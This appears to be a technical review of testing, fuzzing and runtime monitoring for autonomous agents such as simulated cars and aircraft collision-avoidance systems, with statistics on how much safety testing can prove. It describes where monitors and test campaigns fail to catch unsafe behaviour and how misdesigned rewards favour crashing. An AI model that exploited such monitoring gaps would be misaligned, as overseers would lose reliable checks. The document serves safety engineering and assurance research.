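# Automated testing and monitoring of autonomous agents: effects on real-world safety and limits as assurance

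## What the tools do and what is claimed for them

Automated testing and monitoring of autonomous agents means using software to check other software that makes decisions on its own. Some tools search for situations in which an agent fails. Others monitor the agent at work and raise an alarm, or take over, when trouble looks likely. The agents include robotaxis, aircraft collision-avoidance systems, controllers for industrial plants, and software agents, which are language models that act through tools such as a browser or a code terminal. Engineers train many of them, wholly or in part, by reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries actions, receives a numerical score for each, and adjusts until its actions earn a high total. Research on checking such agents is young. *Testing reinforcement learning systems* (Sunba, Hassine and Ahmed, 2026) reviews 49 studies published from 2013 to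 May 2025, 57% of them in 2023 and 2024.

### A simulated car on a highway

In *SMARLA*, Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2023) trained an agent to drive a simulated car on a three-lane highway. At each time step, the agent receives the state, which is 15 numbers describing the motion of its own car and of the vehicles within range. It then moves left, moves right, accelerates, brakes or does nothing. The simulator moves every car forward and returns a reward, which is 0.4 for driving fast, 0.1 for keeping to the rightmost lane and minus 10 for hitting another vehicle. The researchers then rescale the result to between 0 and 1.

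The policy is the learned rule by which the agent picks an action in each state. Training changes that rule to make the expected total reward as high as possible. An episode is one complete run from a starting situation, and for this car it ends after 30 steps or at the first collision. The failure criterion, which decides whether an episode counts as a failure, is a collision.

After 70,000 steps of training, the car drove an average of 29 of the 30 steps in an episode without a crash. When the researchers ran the agent 4,000 times from different starting situations to collect data, 222 episodes, or about one in 18, ended in a collision. The average can still be close to 30 because crashes at that rate shorten the average episode by only about a step.

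### Why such an agent is hard to check

Engineers can check a program that labels photographs one picture at a time, but a driving agent's actions change what it meets next, so recorded traffic makes a poor test. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the other cars in a replay move but are "completely indifferent to your actions". Waymo instead uses simulated traffic that reacts, though real drivers may not react the same way.

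One strange action does not amount to a failure. In *MDPFuzz*, Pang, Yuan and Wang (2021) took an agent that had won one track of a simulated driving competition and forced its steering hard left or hard right in randomly chosen frames of a 100-frame run. With one forced frame per run, the car recovered in all 1,000 runs. Even with half the frames forced, only 11.5% of runs ended in a collision. A tester therefore has to judge whole episodes, and the number of possible episodes is very large. A single neighbouring car with five possible actions at each of 30 steps can follow 5³⁰, or roughly 10²¹, different courses. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) note in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* that safety testing often comes late in development, when the remaining failures can be extremely rare.

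Reading the policy does not help much either. In a conventional controller, an engineer can find the line of code that sets when to brake. A learned policy is usually a neural network. The three agents tested in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) have between 134,000 and 1.5 million numerical weights, none of which corresponds to a rule of the road. Formal verification, which proves mathematically that a system meets a requirement in every case, works on small networks, but Corso and colleagues conclude that it is generally infeasible for networks with millions or billions of weights. Testers mostly treat the policy as a black box, putting it in a situation and watching what happens.

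The reward might look like a ready-made measure of safety, but it is a poor one. A version of the highway exercise in *BXRL* (2026), a paper on explaining the behaviour of trained agents, has this reward at each step:

reward = −1 × collision + 0.4 × speed + 0.1 × lane

The collision term is 1 in a crash and 0 otherwise, while the speed and lane terms run from 0 to 1. A car that holds top speed in the right lane and crashes on the thirtieth step collects 29 × 0.5 − 0.5 = 14. A car that keeps to the right lane for 30 steps without crashing, at a speed that earns no reward, collects 30 × 0.1 = 3. Raising the crash penalty from 1 to 10 lowers the first total to 5, which is still higher than the total for the safe trip. A fast trip without a crash earns 15, so training does push the agent to avoid collisions, but not to give up much speed to do so.

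Published reward formulas have had the same defect. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, worked out the total reward G under nine of them for a car that crashes halfway to its destination and for a car that stays parked. Seven of the nine gave the crash the higher total. The researchers then asked how much risk each formula tolerates, by solving for the probability p of a successful trip at which driving and staying parked score the same:

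G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

None of the nine reward functions required more kilometres per collision than a rough estimate for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. Even the strictest allowed a policy to crash 2,000 times as often as that teenager. All nine came from research papers, and one was for a racing game, where road standards hardly apply, so the result does not describe cars in commercial service. Designers also have a reason to use mild penalties, because a heavy one early in training can teach the agent never to move. Knox and colleagues answer that designers can start with a light penalty and raise it as the driving improves. A high reward is no evidence of safety unless somebody has checked which behaviour earns it, and testers need a separate failure criterion.

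### Three kinds of tool

Testing before release runs the agent in many test cases, each a starting situation or environment setting. In *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026) fix the test case before the agent's first action and change nothing afterwards, so that the scenario stays authentic. Fuzzing automatically generates and alters large numbers of these cases. For the highway car, a fuzzer would shift the positions and speeds of the neighbouring vehicles, run the episode and record any collision. The method of Pang and colleagues keeps an altered start for further alteration if it lowers the total reward or leads to a sequence of states unlike earlier ones. Lin and colleagues object that the reward is often little use as a guide with a well-trained agent, because it stays high almost everywhere. They begin with the cases that seem hardest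 given the task, such as roads with more vehicles, and spread the rest evenly.

The starting situation also has to be survivable. If the car starts at full speed two metres behind a stationary truck, testers can't learn anything about the policy from the crash. *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls such situations "bad states", meaning that an unsafe outcome is certain whatever policy the agent follows from there.

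Corso and colleagues distinguish three aims of testing, which are to find any failure, to find the most likely failure, and to estimate the probability of failure. A fuzzer typically produces examples of crashes rather than a crash rate. Some tools also return a verdict on deployment. *DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for industrial controllers that returns "deploy", "do not deploy" or "abstain". When it returns "abstain", the plant runs on a conventional controller.

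A runtime monitor is a program that watches an agent while it works and warns of or blocks unsafe behaviour. The fallback is the safe action that follows an alarm. Control engineers call this arrangement the Simplex architecture, and devised it to try out new controllers on safety-critical systems. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes four parts: a high-performance controller that nobody has fully verified, a monitor that checks for imminent violations, a backup controller, and a switch between the two controllers. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) applies the design to learned controllers, but warns that engineers must devise a new switching rule for each system.

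On the highway, a monitor would estimate at every step the chance that the episode will end in a collision. Above some threshold, it would trigger the emergency brake or call on a human driver, the two fallbacks that Zolfagharian and colleagues suggest for self-driving vehicles. A low threshold gives early warnings but raises the false alarm rate, the share of safe episodes in which the monitor raises an alarm. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), the same trade-off applies to robots that infer a collision from unexpected torque in their joints, because errors in the robot's model of its own body can set off false alarms and weak contacts can escape detection. Monitors do run on systems too large for formal proof, but *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) describes this as a trade-off because their guarantees are weaker.

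Log review takes place after a run is over. Schirmer (2026), in a doctoral thesis on monitoring drones and similar machines, presents algorithms that analyse a system's log files at this stage. For the highway car, such a program would pick out collisions, as well as near misses that the failure criterion ignores, and pass them to engineers as new test cases or training data. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a program called the Critic that does this kind of work on robotaxi logs. Because the trip under review has already ended, any benefit goes to later passengers and other road users.

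### The claim and the caution

Papers on these tools tend to open by arguing that learned agents are starting to be used where their mistakes can hurt people, so tools that expose or intercept those mistakes will make the agents safer. Lin and colleagues call testing "indispensable", and Zolfagharian and colleagues call runtime monitoring "essential to ensure the safe operation of these agents".

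Papers often qualify these claims within a page. Zolfagharian and colleagues write that testing before release "does not guarantee to uncover all possible corner cases". This is because black-box testing covers only a sample of possible runs. Corso and colleagues explain that each additional run without a failure adds some confidence, but proving that no failure exists could take a prohibitive or even infinite number of runs. A clean test report can therefore be only part of an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

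The caution does not go far enough. The gaps that Sunba and colleagues identify in the literature include a lack of validation in real-world applications and a reliance on simple tasks. Tests in a simulator can show that a tool finds crashes there, but the claim that fewer people will be hurt by deployed agents as a result has mostly been an inference.

Papers differ on how widely learned agents are deployed. Lin and colleagues describe them as widely employed in driving and robot control. Jang and colleagues, who work on papermaking and chemical processes, write that such policies "rarely reach production in safety-critical processes". The accounts differ partly because deployed systems mix reinforcement learning with other methods, which makes it unclear what counts as a learned agent. Waymo, for example, uses reinforcement learning in simulation, alongside training on recorded driving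 and a separate layer that checks each planned path. The aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu, often cited in this literature, chooses its advice from a lookup table. Pang and colleagues note that the neural-network versions are proposals for saving memory. The safety record of a mixed system reflects all its parts, so it provides only partial and indirect evidence about learned policies and the tools that check them.

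### Five conditions for preventing harm

For testing and monitoring together to do what their developers hope, five conditions must all hold.

1. Testing finds the failure. The fuzzer has to reach the particular arrangement of traffic in which the car crashes, and the failure criterion has to count what happens there. If the car forces another driver onto the shoulder without touching anyone, a criterion of "collision" records a success.

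2. The repair works. Engineers commonly retrain the agent on the cases it failed, and the new policy must handle those cases without getting worse elsewhere. To check for this, Kang and colleagues set aside 1,000 random starting configurations and ran the repaired agents on them.

3. Test results carry over to the world. The simulated drivers, sensors and road surface have to resemble the real ones, and the system has to stay within its operating conditions, meaning the places, weather, speeds and tasks for which it is approved or intended. Jang and colleagues write this limit into their method: the guarantee holds only for a declared mix of 70% normal and 30% stressful conditions.

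4. The alarm is right and comes in time. At 30 metres per second, a car braking at 8 metres per second squared needs about 56 metres to stop, so an alarm at 40 metres from a stationary truck is correct and useless unless there is room to swerve. Some monitors forecast violations, while others only recognise them. The one in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) detects a robot's failures as they occur, which may be soon enough for an arm that is fumbling with an object but not for a car at highway speed.

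5. Something acts on the alarm. The brake has to engage, or the human supervisor has to notice and respond, and the response must itself be safe. Hard braking with a lorry close behind may only exchange one collision for another.

A developer who tests an agent but does not monitor it depends on finding failures, fixing them, and having the test results hold in real operation. A developer who relies on a monitor depends on a timely alarm and an effective response, but also on test results holding in real operation, because engineers usually tune the alarm on test data. Log review finds failures that happened in real operation, so they are known to be possible there, but someone may already have been hurt by the time they are found.

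## How much safety a test campaign can prove in theory

A crash during testing gives engineers something to repair, but a campaign with no crashes is harder to interpret because an unsafe agent can pass by luck. If the test cases are a fair sample of what the agent will meet in use, engineers can use probability theory to put an upper limit on the chance that an agent with a given crash rate or worse would pass.

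### The value of a clean record

Suppose an agent fails in a share p of episodes. If testers run n independent episodes under the conditions of real use, the chance that all of them go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. A high p makes a clean campaign unlikely, and by convention statisticians rule out every p that would give it less than a 5% chance. The highest p that survives satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

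p ≈ 3/n

If the simulated highway car completed 3,000 episodes without a collision, the upper limit on its collision rate would be one in 1,000 episodes. A limit ten times lower would take ten times as many collision-free episodes. A single collision in n episodes raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

The 95% in such a result means that an agent less safe than the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of passing. It does not mean that the tested agent has a 95% chance of being within the limit. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, warn that these two interpretations differ radically, though people base decisions on both. Safe agents can also fail the test. One that is ten times safer than the limit has at least one failure in about a quarter of campaigns of this length.

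The formula does not apply to fuzzing, because fuzzed episodes are neither typical of real use nor independent of one another. Running 3,000 fuzzed episodes without a crash is encouraging but does not establish the one-in-1,000 limit.

It is also easy to inflate n by counting related decisions as independent trials. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a monitor that repeatedly decides whether to let a car carry out its plan, and they accept that treating these decisions as independent is "only approximate, at best". At ten decisions a second, a monitor makes 50,000 in 83 minutes, many of them about the same few vehicles. If those minutes contain 500 separate encounters, the justified limit is nearer 3/500 than 3/50,000. Salako and Muhammad's main finding is that logs that record failures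 without separating false alarms from missed dangers can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when an assessor tries to use them cautiously.

### Counting miles

A developer would need to record 300 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that a car causes no more than one death per 100 million miles. This figure comes from treating each mile as a trial and setting 3/n equal to 1/100,000,000, where n is the number of miles driven.

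In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND Corporation study, Kalra and Paddock did this calculation for the 2013 American traffic death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. They used the exact formula n = ln(1 − C)/ln(R), where n is the number of miles driven without a death, C is the confidence level and R is the probability of driving a mile without a death. The result was 275 million miles, which would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

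Demonstrating safety takes the fewest miles when the fleet has a perfect record. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, a developer must observe about (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths, which at the human rate takes 8.8 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock also asked how many miles a fleet must drive to show that it is 20% safer than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists.

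| Aim, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the rate is no higher, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Estimate the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show the rate is 20% lower than for humans | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last requirement rises to 215 billion miles if the death rate improves by 5%. Road testing can therefore answer questions about crashes and injuries long before it can answer questions about deaths, and the comparison takes longer when the car's performance is closer to a human's.

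Kalra and Paddock call even these figures optimistic because the calculations assume a constant failure rate and an exactly known human rate, although the human fatality rate fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. They also cite an estimate that 25% of injuries and 60% of crashes go unreported, which makes the human rate less certain for the outcomes where testing is feasible.

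The conclusion that developers cannot "drive their way to safety" before release rested partly on the small size of fleets in 2016. Waymo has since passed 200 million fully autonomous miles, but it drove them mostly in public service, so passengers and other road users bore the risk while the evidence was being collected. *CUBICS* (2026), a paper on estimating the reliability of learned components, still treats mileage alone as an infeasible way to demonstrate safety against rare catastrophes.

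### Targets set for aircraft

Aviation engineers faced this problem much earlier, with stricter targets. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993), who worked at a NASA research centre, considered a requirement that software fail with a probability of at most 10⁻⁹ during a ten-hour flight. At a constant failure rate, software that just meets this requirement runs for an average of about 10¹⁰ hours between failures. Even with 10,000 copies running simultaneously, the first failure would take about 114 years on average, and they add that a single failure is too few for a sound estimate.

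Testing can take much less time when a system receives inputs rarely, because testers may be able to supply them faster than they would arrive in use. A flight controller handles ten or more inputs a second, while a system that receives one a day has far fewer decisions to get right. Butler and Finelli calculate that if testers could check each daily input in a tenth of a second, the testing time would fall from over a million years to 1.32 years. Some slow industrial processes might gain in this way, but only if the simulated inputs match real ones. Butler and Finelli doubt that the gain is usually so large, because slower systems tend to do more computation per input and someone has to establish the right answer each time.

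Butler and Finelli also tested whether a record of repairs could replace a long test without failures. In one earlier experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. They extended this trend to the required level of 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. Engineers would have to remove 23 bugs, and just finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. The trend might not continue that far, and nobody can gather the data to check.

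Multiplying a policy's error rate by its monitor's miss rate gives their combined failure rate only if the misses are independent of the errors. If a policy errs dangerously once in 10,000 hours and its monitor independently misses one error in 1,000, the pair should fail once in 10 million hours. But a policy and a monitor that learned from the same data may well share blind spots. Butler and Finelli made the same argument about several versions of a program that vote on each output. They describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 separately written versions processed a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence would predict. Testing can reveal a strong correlation between failures, but it can miss a weak one that still makes the calculation badly wrong. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, joint failures happen 1,000 times as often as the calculation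 assumes, yet a century of testing would probably not produce one.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached the same conclusion about failure-free testing alone. If an assessor starts by treating every failure probability as equally likely and then sees n trials without a failure, the assessor should put the chance of another n clean trials at (n + 1)/(2n + 1), or about one half. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, but its guidance acknowledges that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate that way.

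### When the software or the city changes

A failure rate depends on both the agent and its surroundings. It is the chance that the agent fails in each situation, multiplied by how often that situation arises and added up over all situations. Suppose a car fails at one snowy junction in 1,000 and nowhere else. In a city where one mile in 10,000 includes a snowy junction, it fails once in 10 million miles. In a city where one mile in 100 includes one, the same car with the same software fails once in 100,000 miles. A software update changes the chance of failure, and may make the car better in snow but worse in rain.

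Strictly, then, the count of failure-free miles restarts at zero after every change, which seems wasteful when the change is small and probably an improvement. Bayesian methods can give partial credit for the earlier miles. The assessor starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and updates it with the test results. When the data contain no failures, however, the answer depends heavily on the prior. Zhao, Strigini and colleagues therefore ask the assessor for only one or two beliefs and calculate with the least favourable prior that fits them, a method they call conservative Bayesian inference.

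For a single version in a single city, the assessor's belief is that the death rate is at or below some engineering goal ε, with confidence θ. The least favourable prior puts the remaining doubt, 1 − θ, at or just above the limit p that the developer wants to claim. After n miles without a death, the confidence that the rate is below p is at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

In their example, the goal is a death rate 100 times lower than human drivers', but the claim is only that the car is as safe as a human driver. An assessor who is 90% confident beforehand that the car meets the goal needs 69 million miles without a death to reach 95% confidence in the claim. The number is low because the odds start at 9 to 1 and only need to rise to 19 to 1. An assessor who starts with 10% confidence needs 476 million miles, well above Kalra and Paddock's 275 million.

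The reduction in required miles comes entirely from the initial 90%, so that figure needs justification. Zhao and colleagues suggest using simulation results, the record of similar systems, and verification of a simple backup that can bring the car to a safe stop. Under their method, no number of failure-free miles can support a claim better than the engineering goal, and deaths can greatly increase the miles required. In a scenario with 43 deaths, their method needs 79 billion miles, compared with about 5 billion for Kalra and Paddock's approach.

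To carry evidence over to a new city or a new version, the assessor adds a belief that the new situation is no worse than the old. Zhao and colleagues start from 69 million clean miles in the first city and ask how many more the car needs in the second for the same claim:

- with certainty that the second city is no worse, none
- with 99% confidence, about 19 million
- with 80% confidence, about 170 million

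The last figure is higher than the one for the first city, which started with no earlier evidence. The assessor's 90% belief in the engineering goal applies only to the first city. In the least favourable case, the 20% of doubt represents a car that is almost perfect in the first city and slightly too dangerous in the second. Clean miles in the first city don't help rule this out, and beyond a certain point, more of them make it look more likely.

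Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, apply the method to an unchanged car that moves from winter to summer driving in one city. They assume 90% confidence that summer is no worse because adverse scenarios fall from 14% to 9% of the total. In their example, 1,000 clean winter scenarios can replace about 120 summer ones, and the benefit levels off as the winter record grows. This ratio depends on the 90% figure, and the paper gives no formula for deriving that figure from the weather statistics. Software updates, which the paper leaves for future work, are harder to handle because engineers can count rainy days but have no comparable count of what retraining has changed.

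Methods of the same kind can guide a gradual release. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) propose starting a new system on a small scale and using its record of safe operation to justify each expansion. This limits the expected harm at every stage, although the first people exposed to the system encounter it when the least is known about its safety.

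### Sampling danger more often

Ordinary testing is slow because most episodes are uneventful. Importance sampling saves time by running dangerous situations far more often than they occur naturally and then correcting the results for the excess. Feng and colleagues, for instance, used it in accelerated driving tests.

Let P(x) be the natural probability of a situation x, and Q(x) the probability with which the tester samples it. After N runs, the estimated failure rate is

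p̂ = (1/N) × Σ F(xᵢ) × P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ)

where F(xᵢ) is 1 if run i ends in a failure and 0 otherwise. The ratio P/Q is a weight that shrinks each failure in proportion to how much the tester has over-sampled it.

Suppose the agent fails whenever a lorry cuts in at a certain distance and speed, and that this happens naturally in one episode in a million. The tester arranges it in 10% of runs, keeping the natural mix of conditions within that group. Each failure then has a weight of 0.000001/0.1, or one in 100,000. In 1,000 runs the tester expects about 100 failures, so

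p̂ = (100/1,000) × (1/100,000) = 1/1,000,000

With importance sampling, the number of failures varies from one campaign to the next, with a typical relative error of √(0.9/100), or about 10%. Ordinary sampling also needs about 100 failures for that precision, which takes about 100 million runs if one episode in a million fails. Importance sampling therefore cuts the number of runs by a factor of 100,000, to about 1,000.

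Now suppose the agent also fails when low sun shines on a wet road, which happens in five episodes in a million. The tester has not thought of this case, and the sampler never produces it. The true failure rate is six in a million, but the estimate is still one in a million, with a stated error of about 10%. More runs only narrow the error bar around the wrong number. The formula is correct on average only if Q is above zero wherever the agent can fail. The tester cannot tell from the results that this condition is violated, because every run looks the same as it would if the second failure region did not exist.

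The tester can remove the bias in principle by drawing half of the runs from natural conditions and weighting the runs suitably, but 500 natural runs have only a 0.25% chance of including the low sun and wet road. By the 3/n rule, the tester would need 3 million natural runs without a failure outside the lorry scenario to establish with 95% confidence that such failures occur in fewer than one episode in a million. The large reduction in test runs applies to dangers the tester already knows how to produce. Search tools can find more of these dangers, but not those in situations the tools cannot generate.

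The tester also needs to know P to calculate the weights correctly. If lorries cut in three times as often as the tester believes, the estimate is three times too low. Salako and Muhammad note that such accelerated methods typically need detailed data or a validated simulation model, and traffic data are scarcest for rare events.

### Proof in place of sampling

Formal verification avoids sampling by reasoning about every case at once. *Formal Methods for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) describes the goal as finding the policy with the highest reward among those that provably satisfy a safety requirement. Its running example is a simplified Pac-Man game in which the agent must collect food and avoid a ghost.

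The simplest kind of proof concerns one decision. For the highway car, a verifier could prove that the network never chooses to accelerate when a slower car is 10 to 20 metres ahead. That proof covers infinitely many states, which no number of tests could do. It does not prove that the car avoids a collision, because that also depends on what happens after the decision. To cover a whole episode, the verifier needs a model of how the road changes after each action. The verifier uses this model to calculate every state the car could reach after one step, then after two, and so on, and checks that none of them is a collision.

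The computation required grows quickly with the size of the network. Many networks consist of units that output zero for a negative input and pass a positive input through unchanged. Once the verifier fixes which units are on and which are off, the network reduces to a linear formula that is easy to check. But 300 units allow up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, combinations. Verifiers can rule out many combinations together, but the problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm avoids exponential growth in the worst case. Faster methods calculate rough bounds on each layer's output and can handle larger networks, but the bounds widen over successive steps, and the verifier may be unable to determine whether the requirement holds.

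Goodall and colleagues describe a way to avoid analysing the network. Engineers place a runtime monitor, called a shield, around the policy to block any action leading out of the states that a model of the environment marks as safe. The proof then concerns the shield, so the policy can be any size, but the size of the model becomes the difficulty. The model is a Markov decision process, a list of states and actions with the probability of each next state. The highway car's state has 15 numbers, and dividing each into only ten levels gives 10¹⁵ states.

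Both kinds of proof depend on the model. Engineers might prove that a car travelling at 30 metres per second always stops within 60 metres, assuming its brakes deliver at least 7.5 metres per second squared. On a wet road that allows only 5, the car needs 90 metres, so it would hit an obstacle 70 metres ahead even though the proof contains no error. Goodall and colleagues list as an open question what guarantees are possible when nobody knows how the environment behaves.

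Even a small doubt about the model or the argument can outweigh a very strong proof. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, gives the example of newly certified airliner models, 90% of which have an accident probability of 10⁻⁷ per flight, as their makers claim, while 10% have a probability of 10⁻². A passenger on a new model who knows nothing else about it faces a risk of

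0.9 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.1 × 10⁻² ≈ 10⁻³

or about 10,000 times the certified figure. A stronger proof of the first number would barely change the result. What helps, according to Strigini, is a record of safe operation or a more modest backup claim that still holds if the main argument fails. If a separate argument guaranteed that even the bad models had no more than one accident in 10,000 flights, the passenger's risk would fall to about one in 100,000.

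## Experiments with tools that search for failures

Search tools pick out the test cases most likely to fail, which gives engineers failures to study and repair but cannot establish a failure rate. The experiments below test whether these tools find failures that random testing would miss in the same time, and whether an agent is safer after engineers repair what the tools found.

### How the tools choose the next test case

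MDPFuzz, the fuzzer that Pang and colleagues built, begins with two hours of random sampling to fill a pool of starting situations. It runs the agent from each start, runs it again after a small random change to that start, and calculates

sensitivity = |r − r′| / size of the change

where r and r′ are the total rewards of the two runs. A high value suggests that small changes to this start can alter the agent's behaviour sharply. For the next 12 hours, the fuzzer repeats four steps:

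1. It picks a start from the pool, with a probability proportional to the start's sensitivity.
2. It alters the start slightly, for instance by moving the other cars, and checks that the result is still a valid situation.
3. It runs the agent and records any crash.
4. If the agent does not crash, the fuzzer adds the altered start to the pool when the total reward fell or the sequence of states was unusual.

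MDPFuzz measures how unusual a new sequence is by fitting a statistical model to earlier sequences and calculating how densely they cluster around the new one. Across five agents, it found 598 sequences that ended in a crash. In one, a simulated car pulled away from rest without steering and hit a fence five seconds later.

Pang and colleagues credited much of this success to the check for unusual sequences. Mazouni and Gotlieb (2024), in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, found severe bugs in the original code. In one task, the program stored the end of each run in the pool instead of the start, so the fuzzer then altered situations where the agent had already crashed or finished. They rewrote the tool and ran it on seven tasks, with and without the check. Without the check, it always found at least as many failures, including 33% more in simulated driving and 175% more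 on a neural-network version of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance system. The check also more than doubled the running time in most tasks.

Both versions beat random testing on six of the seven tasks. On the seventh, a simulated Moon landing, the agent failed in only about one case in 200, and all three methods performed equally. Mazouni and Gotlieb call this by far the most difficult of their testing tasks. A single task is weak evidence, but safety testers most need search when failures are rare.

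*A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2022) describes STARLA, a tool that searches for failures with a genetic algorithm. STARLA starts from randomly generated episodes, then repeatedly recombines and alters the most promising ones to make new episodes. It favours episodes with a low reward, a high predicted chance of failure, or actions that the agent only narrowly preferred to the next best. A classifier trained on earlier episodes predicts the chance of failure.

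To combine two episodes, STARLA cuts a promising one at a random step, looks for another that passes through a similar state, and swaps their endings. Two states count as similar if the agent's estimate of future reward for each available action is nearly the same in both. STARLA also changes single states slightly and lets the agent continue from there. After at most ten rounds, it runs the agent on the best candidates, because a spliced episode may not match what the agent would do.

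When the task was to balance a pole on a moving cart, STARLA found an average of 2,367 failures, compared with 1,789 for random testing with the same budget of 5,441 episodes. When the task was to drive a car out of a valley, STARLA averaged 466 failures and random testing 390, each with 2,948 episodes. These budgets exclude the random episodes that STARLA starts from. Including them narrows its lead from 32% to 25% on the first task and from 19% to 11% on the second.

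The result is weak evidence about well-trained agents, because the pole-balancing agent failed in a third of random episodes. Some failures also depend on altered observations. When the agent departed from a spliced episode in the final run, STARLA replaced its observation with the state from that episode to steer it back. Zolfagharian and colleagues argue that the replacements were mostly small and that real sensors are imperfect too. That is reasonable, but such a failure shows how the agent behaves with a slightly wrong observation, which is a different test from starting it in a difficult state.

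Prior Random Testing, Lin and colleagues' method, uses no feedback from the agent. An engineer first specifies the values that make the task hardest, and the tool then looks for the largest gaps between existing test cases. Suppose each test case is a single number between 0 and 1, and the tool has already used 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7. The middle of the widest gap, 0.5, is 0.2 from the nearest existing test, but the end point, 1, is 0.3 away. The next test therefore goes at or near 1, and the one after that near 0.5.

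This rule tends to pick values near the edges of the range, which suits tasks where extreme starting values are hardest. If the hardest values lie in the middle, a formula shifts the early tests towards them. When a test case has several numbers, the tool first sets the number with the largest gap, keeps only the earlier test cases that are close to the new value, and repeats this for the remaining numbers.

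Lin and colleagues measured how many test cases each tool needed to find a first failure. They used agents that failed between 56 and 226 times in 100,000 random tests, and averaged the results over 20 repetitions.

| Task | Random testing | Prior Random Testing | MDPFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole on a cart | 492 | 63 | 2,341 |
| Land on the Moon | 533 | 70 | 616 |
| Drive out of a valley | 2,177 | 444 | 96 |
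| Walk as a humanoid robot | 1,261 | 525 | 1,268 |

On the first two tasks, MDPFuzz and the three other guided tools in the experiment were slower than random testing. Every successful pole-balancing run earns the same reward, so reward cannot guide a search toward failures. In the valley task, test cases near the failures earn low rewards, which guide MDPFuzz directly to them. Prior Random Testing did worse than MDPFuzz there because the failures were some distance from the spot the researchers had named as hardest. An engineer's knowledge of the task can make many tests unnecessary, but testing guided by that knowledge does not prioritize dangers that nobody anticipated.

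### Stress testing an aircraft system

A search for any failure can return cases that no agent could reasonably be expected to handle, such as an oncoming driver who swerves across the centre line at the last moment. Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure instead. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) applied it to prototypes of ACAS X, which the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing to replace TCAS, the collision-avoidance system on airliners. ACAS X tells pilots to climb, descend or hold their course, typically 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision. The experiment is evidence about the search method on a real product, but not about learned policies, because ACAS X's advice does not come from a neural network.

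Whereas MDPFuzz and Prior Random Testing set only the starting situation, adaptive stress testing intervenes at every step by choosing the disturbances, which are the random events that the agent has to deal with. In the ACAS X experiment, these were the pilots' manoeuvres when they were not following the system's advice. The search is itself a reinforcement learning problem, with this reward:

- at each step, log p(x | s), where p(x | s) is the probability of disturbance x in state s
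- at the end of a run with a failure, a fixed bonus
- at the end of a run without a failure, minus the distance by which the aircraft missed each other

Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities. Three disturbances with probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.2 have a joint probability of 0.01, and their logarithms add up to −4.6. Three others with probabilities of 0.01, 0.5 and 0.9 have a joint probability of 0.0045, and their logarithms add up to −5.4. If both sequences end in a near collision, the first gets the higher reward. The bonus for a failure is large enough that the search looks first for any failure and then for a more probable one.

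To choose the next disturbance, the tool grows a tree of partial sequences. At each point it follows the branch with the highest value of

Q + c × √(ln N / n)

where Q is the average reward that runs earned after taking that branch, N is the number of visits to the point, n is the number of times the tool has taken the branch, and c is a constant. The first term favours branches that have done well, and the second favours those the tool has seldom tried. From time to time it also adds a new branch. When it reaches a point it has not visited before, it completes the run with random disturbances and uses the result to update Q along the path.

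Lee and colleagues received ACAS X as a compiled program and could not see its internal state. Their tool therefore chose seeds for the simulator's random number generator, which determine the disturbances. Replaying the same seeds reproduces a run exactly, so developers can examine any failure again.

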